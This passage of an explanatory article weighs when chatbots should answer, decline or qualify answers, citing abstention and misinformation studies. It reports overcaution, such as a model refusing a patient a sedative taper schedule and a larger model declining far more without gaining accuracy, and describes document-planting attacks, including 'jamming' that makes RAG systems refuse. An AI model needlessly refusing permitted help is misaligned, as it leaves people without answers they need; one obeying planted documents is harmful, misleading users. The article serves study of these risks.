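| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
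| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots declined to answer much less often over time, which raised correct answers by 14 percentage points and wrong answers by 17. The break-even value of k, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, is therefore 14/17, or about 0.82. If misleading someone about the news does at least as much harm as correcting them does good, the older, more cautious chatbots did slightly better on these questions.

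Doing well on NewsGuard's test doesn't make a chatbot better overall, because the test covers only false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that answering more often and searching the web also made the chatbots more useful for some prompts. The scoring is also strict, since NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a reply that repeats a false claim as misinformation even if the reply urges caution.

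Newer chatbots seem to have improved. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots corrected the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. At that accuracy, answering everything is better than declining everything as long as k is below 3.

### Telling a model the penalty

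Telling a model k, the penalty for a wrong answer, may not be enough to make it decline when it should. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The prompts set the penalty at 1 to 100 points, allowed the models to decline and asked them to maximize their expected score. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, but the models almost never declined at any penalty. As the penalty rose, their expected score soon fell below that of a program that declines every question.

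*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same problem and a partial remedy. Scores on a very difficult exam improved when the researchers used the optimal rule to decide whether to answer, instead of leaving the decision to the model. This suggests that the models' confidence contained useful information that they didn't act on.

How a prompt offers the option to decline can matter more than the size of the penalty, according to studies reviewed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for medical exam questions. Adding an option to decline generally made models more uncertain, and did so far more than separately removing key details from the questions. Ideally the missing details would matter more, since they are the reason to decline.

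Some models respond to a stated penalty, but Yang and Wang found that they may also start declining valid problems. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A user who cares about the threshold for declining should probably check it on questions with known answers.

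### What happens after a rejection

When a model declines, the user usually asks a colleague, tries a search engine or guesses. The rule so far ignores what happens next and gives declining a value of zero. Research on "learning to defer", which *UtilityBench* (2026) discusses, accounts for how well the next decision-maker performs.

Suppose that after a rejection the user turns to another source, which is right with probability q, and that doing so costs h points in time and effort. Declining is then worth q − k(1 − q) − h, and the model should answer only when

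p > q − h / (1 + k)

When k is 3, the basic rule has a model answer only if it is at least 75% sure. That threshold rises to 90% if the user would otherwise ask a records clerk who is right 95% of the time, with 0.2 points deducted for asking. It falls to 60% if the user would otherwise believe a web page that is right 60% of the time, with no deduction. A model that is 70% sure should therefore decline when the user would ask the clerk, but answer when the user would trust the web page.

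NPR provides some evidence about the sources users may turn to when a chatbot declines to answer. It compared how often chatbots completely failed to challenge a falsehood with how often the relevant results on a search engine's first page all repeated it. The chatbots failed less often, even though the test was lenient to the search engines, which passed if they returned a single good link, whether or not a user would click on it. A user who searches after a chatbot declines could therefore easily end up worse informed. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did, so the next answer the user sees may be a worse one from another AI.

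In medicine, doing nothing can be very harmful. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated the possible actions, and the researchers checked which ones the systems recommended. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Across the systems, over 80% of the severe errors came from leaving out something the patient needed.

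If nobody else helped the patient, an assistant that declined every case would thus do more harm than the worst system tested. In practice the doctor would still treat the patient or wait for the specialist, so the 37% figure overstates the harm from declining. Most of the omissions were also gaps in the advice the systems gave, not refusals to advise.

Passing a case to a person isn't always safer either. In a randomized study of 101 doctors by the same researchers, help from AI improved the doctors' treatment plans. However, the doctors often left out valuable recommendations from the AI, and they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. In the formula, q can be lower than p even if the person is an expert.

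A safety refusal can leave a patient in a similar position, though for a different reason. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who is running out of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one to a psychiatrist who asked about a matching case. The replies to the patient did warn against stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get an emergency prescription. AI judges also disagreed about how harmful such omissions are. Across the benchmark, a second judge found no harmful omission in 87% of the replies that the first had marked down for one.

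Declining more often can also reduce the number of correct answers without making the remaining ones more reliable. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 public claims, each with relevant evidence mixed with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion weights judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-weight model from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger model declined far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

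If a model declines too often, people may try to stop it from declining. A company, for example, can instruct its chatbot always to answer, but this instruction lowered most models' accuracy when it was tested in 2026. An overly cautious model could therefore end up giving more wrong answers than a moderately cautious one.

### When someone plants a false document

The case for declining is stronger when someone is trying to mislead the model. Ordinary errors are scattered, but an attacker chooses which question to target and what the wrong answer will be, and one planted page can mislead everyone who asks that question. NewsGuard reports that propagandists, including Russian disinformation operations, exploit chatbots' readiness to answer by spreading false claims through little-read websites, social media posts and AI-generated articles.

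Suppose k is 9, so a model should answer only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time should therefore answer. Attackers then plant documents for one question in ten, and the model gets only 20% of those questions right, so its overall accuracy falls to 87.5%. If it can't tell which questions the attackers have targeted, declining every question is now better than answering every question.

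Declining to answer also gives someone else a chance to find the truth. A buyer who learns that records disagree about a supplier can telephone the supplier or search again, but may place the order without checking if given a confident wrong name.

However, setting a model to decline readily helps only if it has some doubt about its answer. A convincing false document can remove that doubt, as it did for the *DRNOISE* agents that found true records but still gave the planted answer. A model that is 95% confident in a planted answer will give it even if the rule is to decline below 90%. Claude's reputation for caution doesn't guarantee that it will resist false sources. In NPR's test, sources aligned with foreign states appeared more often when Claude failed to correct a falsehood than when it succeeded.

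Attackers can also exploit a system's caution. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted document can make a RAG system decline a question it would otherwise answer. This attack, called jamming, is meant to suppress an answer rather than change it, so a business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Some of the documents made the system say it lacked information, and others made it refuse on safety grounds.

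In the main tests, which used six small models that are now old, jamming blocked 28% to 73% of questions, depending on the model and the setup. The same planted documents blocked at most 13% of questions when tried on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents made specifically for a larger model worked better in a very small test, blocking three questions out of ten for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A filter for unnatural text could detect most of the planted documents, though more natural wording might get past it.

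Shafran and colleagues argue that jamming is harder to notice than a planted falsehood, because people can check a wrong answer against the facts but can't fact-check "I don't know". This is a problem for whoever runs the system, but a refusal usually harms the person asking less than a false answer does. Someone who asks whether a restaurant has had hygiene complaints and gets no answer at least knows that the question is still open.

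### Giving a qualified answer

When documents conflict, a model can report the conflict instead of choosing one answer or declining. For the Marlow Bay lighthouse, reporting that the documents give both 1931 and 1934 is more useful than "I don't know" and less misleading than either date alone.

A small extension of the rule shows when it is best to answer with a warning. Suppose k is 3, so that without a warning a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Suppose also that a warning prevents 80% of the harm from a wrong answer, because most readers check it, but removes 20% of the value of a right answer, because checking takes time. An answer with a warning then earns 0.8 points if it is right and loses 0.6 if it is wrong.

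| Chance of being right | Decline | Qualified answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −0.04 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0 | +0.24 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0 | +0.52 | +0.20 |
| 95% | 0 | +0.73 | +0.80 |

With these invented values, a qualified answer is best whenever the chance of being right is between about 43% and 92%. This assumes that readers take the qualification seriously. If they ignore it, a wrong answer does as much harm as an unqualified one.

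Where the warning appears probably matters a great deal. NPR describes a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. ChatGPT handled a question about a petition in Taiwan better, explaining that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Readers could learn from this what was wrong with the evidence, which they could not learn from a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

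Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who saw none, and in which showing people the retrieved passages was safer. Another study they cite found that an "unsure" verdict from an AI fact-checker still affected what readers believed. Quoting the conflicting passages may therefore work better than describing the model's confidence.

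A model can also leave out a doubtful detail. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response that still meets the required level of confidence. In their example, a model that doesn't know an exact birthday could say "Sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. For the lighthouse, "the early 1930s" fits both dates and would be precise enough for many readers.

Sometimes the correct answer is a qualified one. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* says that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Others presented outdated information as current, which could mislead people about their rights or the support they could claim. Declining would have avoided these errors but left people without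 help, when the answers only needed to include where or when a rule applied.

Qualified answers work less well when software acts on the reply. An automated purchasing agent has to place an order or hold it, so the system needs a separate way to report that two documents conflict, such as a status that stops the order and sends both documents to a person.
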